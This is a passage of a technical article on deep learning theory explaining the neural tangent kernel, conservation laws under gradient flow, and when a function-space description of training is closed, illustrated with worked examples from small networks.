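# Function-space and parameter-space descriptions of neural network training, and when the function-space description fails

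## What are the two ways of describing how a network trains?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function fits a set of examples. A parameter-space description of training tracks the parameters, while a function-space description tracks the network's outputs, which are usually all that a user sees. The parameters determine the outputs, so tracking the parameters is enough to track the outputs. Tracking the outputs is generally not enough to track the parameters, and much of the theory of wide networks concerns the special conditions under which it is.

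### Networks, losses and gradient flow

We write the network as $f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the input (for example, the pixel values of an image) and $\theta$ is the list of all the trainable numbers. We assume the output is a single number; with several outputs, the formulas below have the same form, but small matrices replace some of the numbers. The network has one or more hidden layers between the input and the output. Each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

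Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treats training as motion in several spaces. Over training time $t$, the parameters $\theta_t$ trace a path through the space of parameter lists, starting from a random $\theta_0$, while the function $f_t(x) = f(x, \theta_t)$ traces a path through a space of functions. Many parameter lists give the same function. In the simplest case, which Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) give in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer and moving their weights with them changes the list but not the function. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, add a continuous version for networks built on the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$. For example, doubling the weights coming into a neuron and halving the weight going out leaves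 every output of the network unchanged.

Training needs a set of $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its target, and a loss, which is a number measuring how badly the outputs miss the targets. The standard choice for theory is the square loss,

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f(x_i, \theta) - y_i\big)^2 .$$

Its derivative with respect to the output on example $i$ is $f(x_i,\theta) - y_i$, the residual on that example. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps against its gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move continuously:

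$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t).$$

(Some authors keep $\eta$ in this equation, or average the loss over examples instead of summing. Either choice only changes the units of time.)

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of training as architecture, data, task and learning rule, and points out that a researcher can write down all the equations of motion and record every weight during training. The paper sees complexity as the obstacle, since the equations are nonlinear, coupled and very high-dimensional. Halverson puts the parameter count of the strongest current networks in the trillions. It would therefore help to have an equation for the network's outputs instead.

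### From parameters to outputs

Such an equation takes three lines. Pick any input $x$, in the training set or not, and apply the chain rule to $f_t(x) = f(x, \theta_t)$:

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f_t(x) \cdot \frac{d\theta_t}{dt}$$

$$= -\nabla_\theta f_t(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

$$= -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_t(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_t(x_i)}_{K_t(x,\,x_i)} \; \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t(x_i)} .$$

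The second line substitutes gradient flow. The third uses the chain rule again, this time on the loss, which depends on the parameters only through the $m$ training outputs. (A penalty on the size of the weights would break that assumption and add a term.)

The last factor, $\partial L/\partial f_t(x_i)$, is the rate at which the loss would rise if the output at training example $i$ rose. For the square loss, it is the residual. The first factor, $K_t(x, x_i)$, determines how much a correction at $x_i$ changes the output at $x$. It is the inner product of two gradients, each listing how sensitive one output is to every parameter. If the same parameters move both outputs in the same direction, the inner product is large and positive, and a correction at $x_i$ moves the output at $x$ the same way. If the two outputs depend on different parameters, the inner product is zero and training on $x_i$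 doesn't change the output at $x$. The minus sign makes outputs fall where they are too high. The sum adds up the influence of all the training examples.

The function $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced and named in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A kernel here is a symmetric function of two inputs that behaves like an inner product. Because $K_t$ is an inner product of gradients, the loss cannot rise under gradient flow. For the square loss with residuals $r_i$, the loss changes at the rate $-\sum_{i,j} r_i K_t(x_i, x_j) r_j$, which equals minus the squared length of the parameter gradient.

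Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so the equation gives only the leading term of the change in the network's output. Bahri and colleagues expand this change for one step and find a correction proportional to $\eta^2$ that involves second derivatives of the network. The correction vanishes under gradient flow, where the step size goes to zero.

### The kernel of a one-hidden-layer network

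The kernel is easy to compute by hand for a network with one hidden layer. Let it have $n$ neurons with nonlinear function $\phi$, input weights $w_j$ (a vector for each neuron) and output weights $a_j$, and leave out the constant offsets:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, \phi(w_j \cdot x).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the output at a moderate size when $n$ is large and the weights start as independent random numbers. The derivatives are

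$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\phi(w_j\cdot x), \qquad \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\, a_j\, \phi'(w_j \cdot x)\, x .$$

Multiply each derivative at $x$ by the same derivative at $x'$ and add everything up:

$$K(x,x') = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x')}_{\text{from the output weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{(x\cdot x')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2\, \phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x')}_{\text{from the input weights}} .$$

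Bahri and colleagues give the same formula with the variances of the initial weights left in. The part from the output weights compares the hidden-layer activations at the two inputs. If only the output weights were trained, this part would be the entire kernel, and it would never change because the activations would stay fixed. The part from the input weights depends on the overlap of the raw inputs, the slopes of the neurons at both inputs, and the squares of the output weights. A neuron with a small output weight contributes little here, because changing its input weights barely affects the output. In deeper networks, the same division recurs at every layer. Jacot and colleagues interpret the two terms of their layer-by-layer formula as the learning done by the last layer and by the layers below it.

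For example, a network with two ReLU neurons and a one-dimensional input might have $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$, $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$. The first neuron is active only for positive inputs and the second only for negative ones. For $x = 1$ and $x' = 2$, the output-weight part is $\tfrac12(1 \cdot 2) = 1$ and the input-weight part is $2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 4$, so $K(1,2) = 5$. If the output at the training input 2 is too high by 0.1, training on it therefore lowers the output at 1 at a rate of 0.5. For $x = 1$ and $x' = -1$, no neuron is active for both inputs, so both parts are zero and training on $-1$ has no immediate effect on the output at 1.

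Lowering $a_1$ from 2 to 1, with everything else fixed, reduces the kernel value $K(1,2)$ from 5 to 2. Training changes $a_1$, so it can change the kernel too.

### Why the output equation is not yet a closed description

The output equation is exact for every differentiable network under gradient flow, at any width. (ReLU has a kink at zero, where one fixes a slope by convention.) The equation still depends on the parameters, though not explicitly, because the kernel $K_t$ depends on $\theta_t$. To compute how the outputs will change over the next instant, one needs the current kernel, and computing that kernel requires the current parameters.

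A description of training is closed if the current values of its quantities determine their future values, given the data, the loss and the learning rate. For example, the position of a thrown ball is not a closed description of its motion, because a ball at the same place might be rising or falling. Adding velocity makes the description closed, since position and velocity together determine where the ball goes next, given gravity.

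The full list $\theta_t$, though enormous, is a closed description under gradient flow, because nothing else on the right-hand side of the parameter equation changes. A function-space description is a closed description whose only changing quantities are the network's outputs. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, use "function space picture" in much this sense, meaning that the function's current values determine its next change without the activations inside the network. When the outputs alone do not give a closed description, the other quantities that one must track are called the extra state.

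The kernel is an obvious candidate for the extra state. Bahri and colleagues treat $K_t$ as a new variable with its own equation, but this is not enough, because the kernel's rate of change involves second derivatives of the network with respect to its parameters. Those are in general new quantities with their own rates of change. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, call this the closure problem and point out that two parameter settings can have the same errors and the same kernel, yet the kernel can change differently from each. Tracking all of $\theta_t$ always solves the problem, but the interesting cases are those where a much smaller set of variables is enough.

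The function-space description needs no state beyond the outputs if the kernel keeps its initial value $K_0$ throughout training, because $K_0$ is then a known constant in the output equation. With the square loss, the equation is also linear and has an explicit solution.

### What one needs to know at initialisation

With a frozen kernel it is possible to track training from values at initialisation alone, but that phrase needs some care, because the initial outputs are not quite enough by themselves. Suppose one wants the output at a query input $x$ after training for a time $t$. Besides the data, the loss and the learning rate, which are given, the calculation takes two things:

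- the initial outputs $f_0(x_1), \dots, f_0(x_m)$ on the training inputs, and $f_0(x)$ on the query;
- the kernel values $K_0(x_i, x_j)$ between all pairs of training inputs, and $K_0(x, x_i)$ between the query and each of them.

The $m$ training outputs form a closed system because the pressures on the right-hand side of the equation exist only at training inputs. A query output depends on the training outputs but does not affect them. We can therefore solve for the training outputs once and then compute each query output separately, without handling the whole function.

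One can calculate the kernel of a particular finite network from the gradients at $\theta_0$, after which the initial parameters are no longer needed. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) do this for the linear approximation of a network around its starting point, and obtain the approximation's outputs at any training time without running gradient descent. How well these outputs predict those of the original network depends on how nearly its kernel stays constant during training.

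In the limit of infinite width, the kernel can be computed without knowing $\theta_0$. Both parts of the one-hidden-layer kernel are averages over $n$ neurons, and at initialisation the neurons are independent random draws from the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the averages converge to their expected values as $n$ grows. Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks of any depth, the initial kernel tends to a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights. The initial outputs stay random even in this limit, and the particular draw of weights affects the calculation only through them. Jacot and colleagues also proved that the limiting kernel stays constant during training under their scaling, but Yang and Hu showed that other scalings let the network keep learning features at infinite width.

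### Why theorists wanted the change of view

Jacot and colleagues wanted a guarantee about where training ends up. The square loss is convex as a function of the $m$ outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_m)$, with a single minimum where every output equals its target. It is generally not convex in the parameters. For example, a network $f = a w$ with two parameters, trained on one input equal to 1 with a target of 1, fits perfectly at both $(a, w) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If the loss were convex in the parameters, the midpoint $(0, 0)$ would also be a minimum, but the output there is 0 and the loss is ½.

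In function space, training changes the network's outputs to reduce the loss, in a direction that the kernel determines. Jacot and colleagues show that if the kernel is fixed and positive definite on the training inputs, meaning that any nonzero set of residuals changes the outputs, the loss keeps falling until its derivatives with respect to the outputs are zero. For a convex loss, this happens only at a global minimum.

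Convexity alone does not guarantee this result, which also depends on the kernel. In the two-parameter example, the kernel is $a^2 + w^2$. At $(0,0)$ it is zero, so the output stays at 0 with a residual of $-1$, even though the loss is convex in the output and has a nonzero slope there. The difficulty that looked like non-convexity in parameter space appears in function space as a vanishing kernel. This cannot happen if the kernel is positive definite at the start and stays constant during training.

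The equation also covers inputs outside the training set, so a known kernel describes both how a network fits its training data and how it generalises. Jacot and colleagues were puzzled that networks large enough to fit random labels still do well on real data, and noted that kernel methods, an older and better understood family of learning algorithms, behave in the same way. Huang and Deng credit the frozen-kernel theory with some of the first rigorous links between the two fields, but they also state clearly that a fixed kernel cannot represent a network changing its internal features as it learns.

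## Why can two networks with the same outputs train differently?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to the same training example, because the output equation also contains the kernel, which depends on the parameters. A network with two parameters is enough to show this, and for that network one can work out exactly what to track besides the output.

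### A network with two parameters

Take the earlier two-parameter network, now written $f(x) = abx$, and train it on one example with input 1 and target $y$. The output on that example is $f = ab$. With the square loss, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -(f-y)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -(f-y)\,a .$$

The kernel is $a^2+b^2$, so the output equation reads

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -(f-y)\,(a^2+b^2).$$

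Suppose $y = 1$ and compare three starting points, $(a,b) = (0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$. In all three cases, the output is 0 for every input and the residual is $-1$. From $(0,0)$ the output never changes. From $(1,0)$ it starts to rise at speed 1, and from $(10,0)$ at speed 100. The outputs alone therefore cannot determine how the outputs will change during training.

The missing information is a single number, $c = a^2 - b^2$. It stays constant during training, because

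$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 2a\,\frac{da}{dt} - 2b\,\frac{db}{dt} = -2(f-y)(ab - ba) = 0 .$$

Since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2$, the kernel equals $\sqrt{c^2+4f^2}$, and the output equation becomes

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -(f-y)\sqrt{c^2+4f^2}.$$

The equation no longer contains the parameters, so the pair $(f, c)$ is a closed description. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) gives the same equation for a general loss. The pair does not quite determine the parameters, since $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$ have the same $f$ and $c$. But they also have the same kernel, so the difference never affects the output.

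The value of $c$ also determines how good an approximation a frozen kernel would be:

| Start $(a,b)$ | $c$ | Kernel at $f=0$ | Kernel at $f=1$ | Time to reach $f=0.9$ | Time predicted with a frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | not reached | never | never |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| $(10,0)$ | 100 | 100 | 100.02 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When $c = 100$, the term $4f^2$ hardly matters and the kernel is nearly constant. When $c = 1$, the kernel more than doubles and the frozen-kernel prediction is too slow by about half. Both cases have the same architecture, data, loss and initial outputs.

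The extreme case is $c=0$, where the kernel is $2|f|$. If training starts at $a = b = 0.1$, the output is initially 0.01 and the kernel grows from 0.02 to 2, so the output rises slowly at first and then quickly. If training starts at $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.1$, the output is initially $-0.01$ and rises slowly towards 0 but never passes it, because the kernel is 0 there.

### The kernel depends on which equivalent parameters one has

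Larger networks can produce the same function with many more settings of their weights. The two-neuron ReLU network whose kernel value $K(1,2)$ was 5 had $w_1 = 1$ and $a_1 = 2$. Rescaling them to $w_1 = 4$ and $a_1 = \tfrac12$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the kernel. The output weights' contribution to $K(1,2)$ rises from 1 to 16 and the input weights' contribution falls from 4 to 0.25, so $K(1,2)$ becomes 16.25.

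Only some of these changes affect the kernel. Renumbering the neurons reorders the entries of the gradients but doesn't change their inner products, so the kernel stays the same. Rescaling stretches some parameter directions and shrinks others, so it generally changes the inner products.

With more than one input dimension, rescaling can change the kernel's shape as well as its size. Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, analyses a single linear neuron $f(x) = a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is now a vector. Its kernel is

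$$K(x,x') = a^2\,(x\cdot x') + (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x'),$$

and the constant of the motion is $c = a^2 - \|w\|^2$. The function depends only on the vector $\beta = aw$. As long as $a$ is not zero, $\beta$ and $c$ determine both terms of the kernel, and Kunin obtains a closed equation for $\beta$.

If $c$ is large and positive, the first term dominates and barely changes, and training resembles ordinary linear regression. If $c$ is large and negative, the second term dominates. The network can then adjust its response quickly only along the current direction of $w$, and it must turn $w$ to fit the rest. Kunin calls this case "delayed rich" because training looks lazy at first and the kernel changes later. When $c = 0$ and the weights start small, $\beta$ changes direction quickly and length slowly, so the neuron first aligns with the target and then grows.

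At $a=0$, even the pair $(\beta, c)$ does not determine how the network trains. For example, $w = (10, 0)$ and $w = (0, 10)$ both give the zero function with $c = -100$. On a training example with input $(0,1)$, the first network has kernel value 0 and cannot start learning, while the second has kernel value 100.

### Balance between layers

The constant $c$ comes from the rescaling symmetry. Take one hidden neuron of a ReLU network, with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $s$ and dividing $a$ by $s$ leaves the output alone, so the derivative with respect to $s$ is zero. At $s=1$ this means

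$$w\cdot\nabla_w f - a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 0$$

for every input. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so it obeys the same identity. Under gradient flow, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(a^2 - \|w\|^2\big) = -2\Big(a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - w\cdot\nabla_w L\Big) = 0 .$$

In a deeper ReLU network, the same argument applies to each hidden neuron. The sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights, counting any bias as an incoming weight, stays at its initial value. We call this difference the neuron's balance.

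Linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, have more constants because the next layer can undo any mixing of the hidden neurons by an invertible matrix. If $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, the whole matrix $W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1} - W_i W_i^\top$ stays constant. Its diagonal entries are the balances of the individual neurons.

In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) define a conservation law as a function of the parameters that stays constant under gradient flow for any training data. They prove that, apart from degenerate settings, two-layer linear and ReLU networks without biases have no independent laws beyond those already known. In a 2025 paper, Marcotte and colleagues extend the result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth with at least two neurons per layer, which have exactly one independent law per hidden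 neuron.

The balances affect what kind of function a ReLU network learns. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and one input, whose graphs are straight segments joined at kinks. If the input weights are much larger than the output weights, so the balances are strongly negative, the kinks barely move and training mostly changes the output weights. This is kernel training, and in wide networks with suitable initial weights it produces smooth cubic curves through the data. If the output weights are much larger, the kinks move and gather at training points, which produces a function made of straight pieces.

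A large output weight made training lazy in Kunin's linear neuron, but it has the opposite effect in the ReLU network. In both networks, a large output weight means that training mostly changes the input weights. A linear neuron with a fixed output weight is linear in its input weights, so its kernel does not change. In a ReLU network, changing the input weights changes which inputs activate each neuron, which changes the kernel. *Get rich quick* (2024) similarly finds that fast feature learning needs balanced layers in linear networks, but that nonlinear networks can learn features faster when the earlier layers learn faster.

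### Why the laws do not close the description in general

For $f = ab$, the outputs and the conservation laws are together enough to determine how the outputs change during training. Marcotte and colleagues show in the same 2025 paper that this also holds for a linear network with one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons. It no longer holds when the network has two inputs and two outputs.

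Consider two linear networks with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, in which all weights not listed are zero:

- In network A, neuron 1 connects input 1 to output 1, with incoming weight ½ and outgoing weight 2. Neuron 2 connects input 2 to output 2, with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight ½.
- In network B, neuron 1 connects input 2 to output 2, with incoming weight ½ and outgoing weight 2. Neuron 2 connects input 1 to output 1, with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight ½.

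Both networks return their input unchanged. In both, neuron 1 has balance 3.75, neuron 2 has balance $-3.75$, and the one remaining conserved quantity is zero. Suppose we train each network on the input $(0,1)$ with target $(1,1)$, so only output 1 is wrong. The kernel for output 1 on this input is the sum of the squared weights into output 1 and the squared weights out of input 2. This is $4+4=8$ in network A and $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ in network B. Network A therefore initially corrects its error 16 times faster, although both networks have the same outputs and conserved quantities.

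The network has eight weights. Four numbers specify its function and there are three independent conservation laws, which leaves one number undetermined. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, attribute this to rotations of the hidden neurons, a symmetry with no corresponding conservation law. They conclude that the initial conserved values do not determine which of the equivalent solutions training will reach. In their example, where the network learns to multiply its input by a constant, the laws still fix the singular values of both learned weight matrices.

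Marcotte and colleagues find that this failure is typical of two-layer linear networks. If the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output, and both weight matrices have full rank, the function can follow a closed equation for every loss only when the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity. (They allow losses with sharp changes between smooth pieces.)

A modest amount of extra state repairs the description. Write the network as $Z = UV^\top$, with $U$ holding the outgoing weights and $V$ the incoming ones, and let $G$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $Z$. Then

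$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = -\,UU^\top G - G\,VV^\top, \qquad \frac{d(UU^\top)}{dt} = -\,GZ^\top - ZG^\top,$$

with a similar equation for $VV^\top$. The three matrices $Z$, $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$ form a closed description whose size depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and not on the number of hidden neurons.

In a deep ReLU network, each path from an input to an output has a path product, which is the product of the weights along it. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for almost all parameter settings, the path products and the balances together determine the weights locally, and therefore the future of training. But the training outputs do not determine the path products. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons, one output and no offsets has 11,100 weights and only 200 balances. Even with 1,000 training outputs also held fixed, the weights can still change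 in at least 9,900 independent directions without altering the outputs or balances, and the kernel can generally change along those directions. Adding the path products makes the description sufficient to predict training, but they contain nearly as much information as the full list of weights.

### Which laws survive finite steps

With finite steps, most of these laws hold only approximately. Each step is perpendicular to the gradient of the conserved quantity, so the quantity doesn't change to first order in the learning rate $\eta$, but a quadratic quantity such as a balance still changes by a term proportional to $\eta^2$. In the product model, one step multiplies $c$ by $1 - \eta^2(f-y)^2$, so $c$ is no longer constant and becomes part of the state.

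*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) bounds the drift after $k$ steps by a constant times $\eta^2 k$, assuming bounded gradients, which deep networks do not always have. Since $k$ steps cover a training time of $\eta k$, the bound for a fixed training time is proportional to $\eta$. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured a similar rate in ReLU networks, where total drift grew as about $\eta^{1.16}$ over a 10,000-fold range of learning rates.

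A conservation law that is linear in the parameters has no second-order term, so it holds exactly, apart from rounding. One of the symmetries Kunin lists gives such a law. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns a score for each class into probabilities, and adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change those probabilities. The sum of the class weight vectors therefore stays constant under plain gradient descent, even when each step uses a random subset of the examples.

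Symmetry in the data can also produce a conservation law that holds under finite training steps. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) tests this with a linear model trained on four random points and their cyclic rearrangements. The symmetry fixes the direction of one part of the weights, so a finite step can only rescale that part. The corresponding conserved quantity stayed constant to nearly numerical precision for 150 steps, but it changed by several orders of magnitude when the rearranged points were left out.

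Balance laws in the attention layers of language models also relate the query weights to the key weights, and the value weights to the output weights. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked these balances in a six-layer character-level model trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with a constant learning rate of 0.01. As a control, they also tracked sums of the same matrices, to which no balance law applies. The query–key balances drifted much less than the sums throughout training. The value–output balances did too in four layers, but in the other two they did so only for the first 5,000 steps.

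## When are the initial outputs enough to predict training?

With a frozen kernel and the square loss, solving the output equation gives a formula for the outputs at any training time.

### Solving the output equation

Let $\mathbf f_t$ be the vector of the $m$ training outputs at time $t$, $\mathbf y$ the vector of targets, and $\mathbf K$ the $m \times m$ matrix with entries $K_0(x_i,x_j)$. On the training inputs, the output equation reads

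$$\frac{d\mathbf f_t}{dt} = -\mathbf K(\mathbf f_t - \mathbf y).$$

The targets do not change, so the residuals $\mathbf r_t = \mathbf f_t - \mathbf y$ obey $d\mathbf r_t/dt = -\mathbf K \mathbf r_t$. With one training example, the residual decays exponentially. With several, the solution has the same form but uses a matrix exponential:

$$\mathbf r_t = e^{-\mathbf K t}\,\mathbf r_0, \qquad \mathbf f_t = \mathbf y + e^{-\mathbf K t}(\mathbf f_0 - \mathbf y).$$

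The eigenvectors of $\mathbf K$ make this concrete. Each eigenvector $\mathbf v_j$ is a pattern of errors across the training set that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_j \ge 0$ sets the speed:

$$\mathbf v_j\cdot \mathbf r_t = e^{-\lambda_j t}\;\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf r_0 .$$

Error patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first, and a pattern with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, before the network has learned much of the slow patterns. This reduces overfitting if the slow patterns contain much of the noise in the targets.

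For a new input $x$, let $\mathbf k(x)$ be the vector of kernel values $K_0(x,x_i)$. The output at $x$ changes at the rate $-\mathbf k(x)\cdot\mathbf r_t$. Integrating from 0 to $t$ gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \mathbf k(x)^\top \mathbf K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\mathbf K t}\big)(\mathbf y - \mathbf f_0).$$

Here we assume that $\mathbf K$ is positive definite, so it has an inverse. For gradient descent with finite steps, Lee and colleagues replace $e^{-\mathbf K t}$ with $(I-\eta\mathbf K)^s$, where $s$ is the number of steps, and keep the rest of the formula the same.

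At long times the exponential vanishes and leaves

$$f_\infty(x) = \mathbf k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x) - \mathbf k(x)^\top \mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf f_0\Big].$$

The term with $\mathbf y$ is the prediction of kernel regression, a standard method that predicts with a weighted sum of the kernel values $K_0(x,x_i)$, with weights chosen so that the sum equals the target at every training input. The bracket is what remains of the initial function, which is the initial output at $x$ minus the value kernel regression would predict there from the initial training outputs. It is zero at the training inputs but generally nonzero elsewhere.

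### An example with two training points

Suppose that the initial function is zero, the targets are $(1,-1)$, and

$$\mathbf K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf k(x) = (0.8,\ 0.2).$$

The eigenvectors of $\mathbf K$ point along $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.5, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.5. The initial residual is $(-1,1)$, which lies entirely along the slow direction, so $\mathbf r_t = e^{-0.5t}(-1,1)$. The output at the new input therefore rises at the rate $(0.8-0.2)\,e^{-0.5t}$, and

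$$f_t(x) = 1.2\,\big(1-e^{-0.5t}\big).$$

The final prediction, 1.2, is larger than either target. The kernel regression weights are $\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y = (2,-2)$. They are this large because the positive kernel value between the two training inputs tends to move their outputs together, while the targets require them to move in opposite directions. If the targets were $(1,1)$, the residuals would decay three times as fast and the final prediction would be about 0.67.

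With targets $(1,0)$, the initial residual contains both patterns in equal amounts. The second training output starts at its target of 0, but correcting the first output raises it to about 0.19 before it returns. Its path therefore depends on the first example's error.

A nonzero initial function changes the prediction at the new input. If the initial outputs are $(0.2,-0.2)$ on the training inputs and 0.5 at $x$, training removes 0.24 of the 0.5 and leaves 0.26. The final prediction is then 1.46 instead of 1.2, although the network still fits both targets exactly.

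### The same statement in parameter space

A frozen kernel has a simple counterpart in parameter space. The linearised model replaces the network by its tangent at $\theta_0$,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

which is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input. Its gradients never change, so its kernel is always $K_0$. If the network's own kernel also stays at $K_0$ during training, both obey the same output equation from the same initial outputs, and their outputs agree at all times.

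Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, state a converse, that if the kernel is the same at every point of parameter space, the network must be linear in its parameters. A constant $K(x,x)$ means that the gradient of the output has the same length $c$ everywhere. The output can then change by at most $c$ per unit of distance, and it changes at exactly that rate along a path that follows the gradient, so the path must be a straight line. The surfaces on which the output is constant are therefore flat.

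The assumption must hold over the whole parameter space. For example, the function $\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2}$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at the origin, but it is not linear. The closed-form solution requires only that the kernel stay constant along the training path.

Real networks are only approximately linear, and the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, called the Hessian, controls how approximately. Liu and colleagues show that if the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $\epsilon$ throughout a ball of radius $R$ around $\theta_0$, the kernel changes by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon R$ within that ball. They then prove that the Hessian shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, while the gradient keeps its size, under these conditions:

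- every hidden layer is wide, with width at least $n$;
- the nonlinear function is smooth, which excludes ReLU from the proof;
- the output layer is linear;
- the weights start as independent Gaussian numbers, with layer multipliers such as the $1/\sqrt n$ used earlier.

The result holds in a ball of any fixed radius, and for the square loss, one such ball contains the solution that gradient descent finds. The result can fail if a single hidden layer is narrow, even if all the others are infinitely wide.

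In the linearised model, the parameters carry no information about training that the outputs lack. Gradient flow moves the parameters only along the $m$ training gradients, so the displacement is a combination of them:

$$\theta_t - \theta_0 = \sum_{i=1}^m c_i(t)\,\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i), \qquad \mathbf c(t) = \mathbf K^{-1}(\mathbf f_t - \mathbf f_0).$$

Given the starting point, the training outputs and the current parameters determine each other. In the example above, $\mathbf c(t) = (2,-2)(1-e^{-0.5t})$. Even if the model had a billion parameters, they would move along a straight line and stop at distance 2 from where they started.

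### Other losses

For a general loss, the equation on the training inputs becomes

$$\frac{d\mathbf f_t}{dt} = -\mathbf K\,\nabla_{\mathbf f} L(\mathbf f_t).$$

The right-hand side still depends only on the current outputs and known constants, so the description remains closed. But the equation is generally nonlinear and usually has to be solved numerically, and the patterns of error no longer decay independently.

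Many regression losses lead to the same endpoint by different paths. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove this in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* for differentiable losses whose derivative is zero only when every output equals its target, such as the sums of $|f(x_i)-y_i|^p$ with $p>1$. With any of these losses, the parameters move only along the training gradients and finish at a point that fits the data. Only one point meets both conditions, and it is the solution closest to $\theta_0$. In the example, training with fourth powers instead of squares would still end at 1.2, though it would approach that value much more slowly.

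Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, behaves differently because it has no minimum at finite outputs. Consider a single example from the positive class in a two-class problem, with loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$ and kernel value $\kappa$. From $f_0=0$, the output follows

$$f_t + e^{f_t} = \kappa t + 1 .$$

It reaches about 2.2 at $\kappa t=10$ and 6.9 at $\kappa t=1000$, and it keeps growing logarithmically with time. Although the equation is closed, the parameters eventually leave any ball of fixed radius, and guarantees about the kernel inside that ball then stop applying. Lee and colleagues saw a related problem in practice with cross-entropy. If a network and its linearised model had already separated before the outputs began their steady growth, the gap between them became much worse at late times.

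The choice of output also matters. Liu and colleagues trained networks ending in a softmax, at widths from 30 to a million, and measured two kernels in the same training runs. The kernel of the scores that enter the softmax became nearly constant as the width grew, while the kernel of the resulting probabilities changed substantially at every width. This is why the theory usually treats the scores as the output and the softmax as part of the loss.

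The kernel of the probabilities changes without adding any extra state, however. For a single output $\tilde f = \psi(f)$, where $f$ has a frozen kernel and $\psi$ is a fixed function with positive slope, the chain rule gives

$$\tilde K_t(x,x') = \psi'(f_t(x))\;\psi'(f_t(x'))\;K_0(x,x').$$

One can recover $f_t$ from $\tilde f_t$, so the current outputs determine the current kernel. The same is true of the softmax, because its derivatives depend only on the probabilities. A function-space description therefore doesn't require a frozen kernel, although a frozen kernel is sufficient.

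### The kernel at infinite width

The kernel $K_0$ of a particular network depends on its random initial weights. This dependence disappears at infinite width, because the averages over neurons in $K_0$ converge to their expected values by the law of large numbers. We can compute these expected values one layer at a time.

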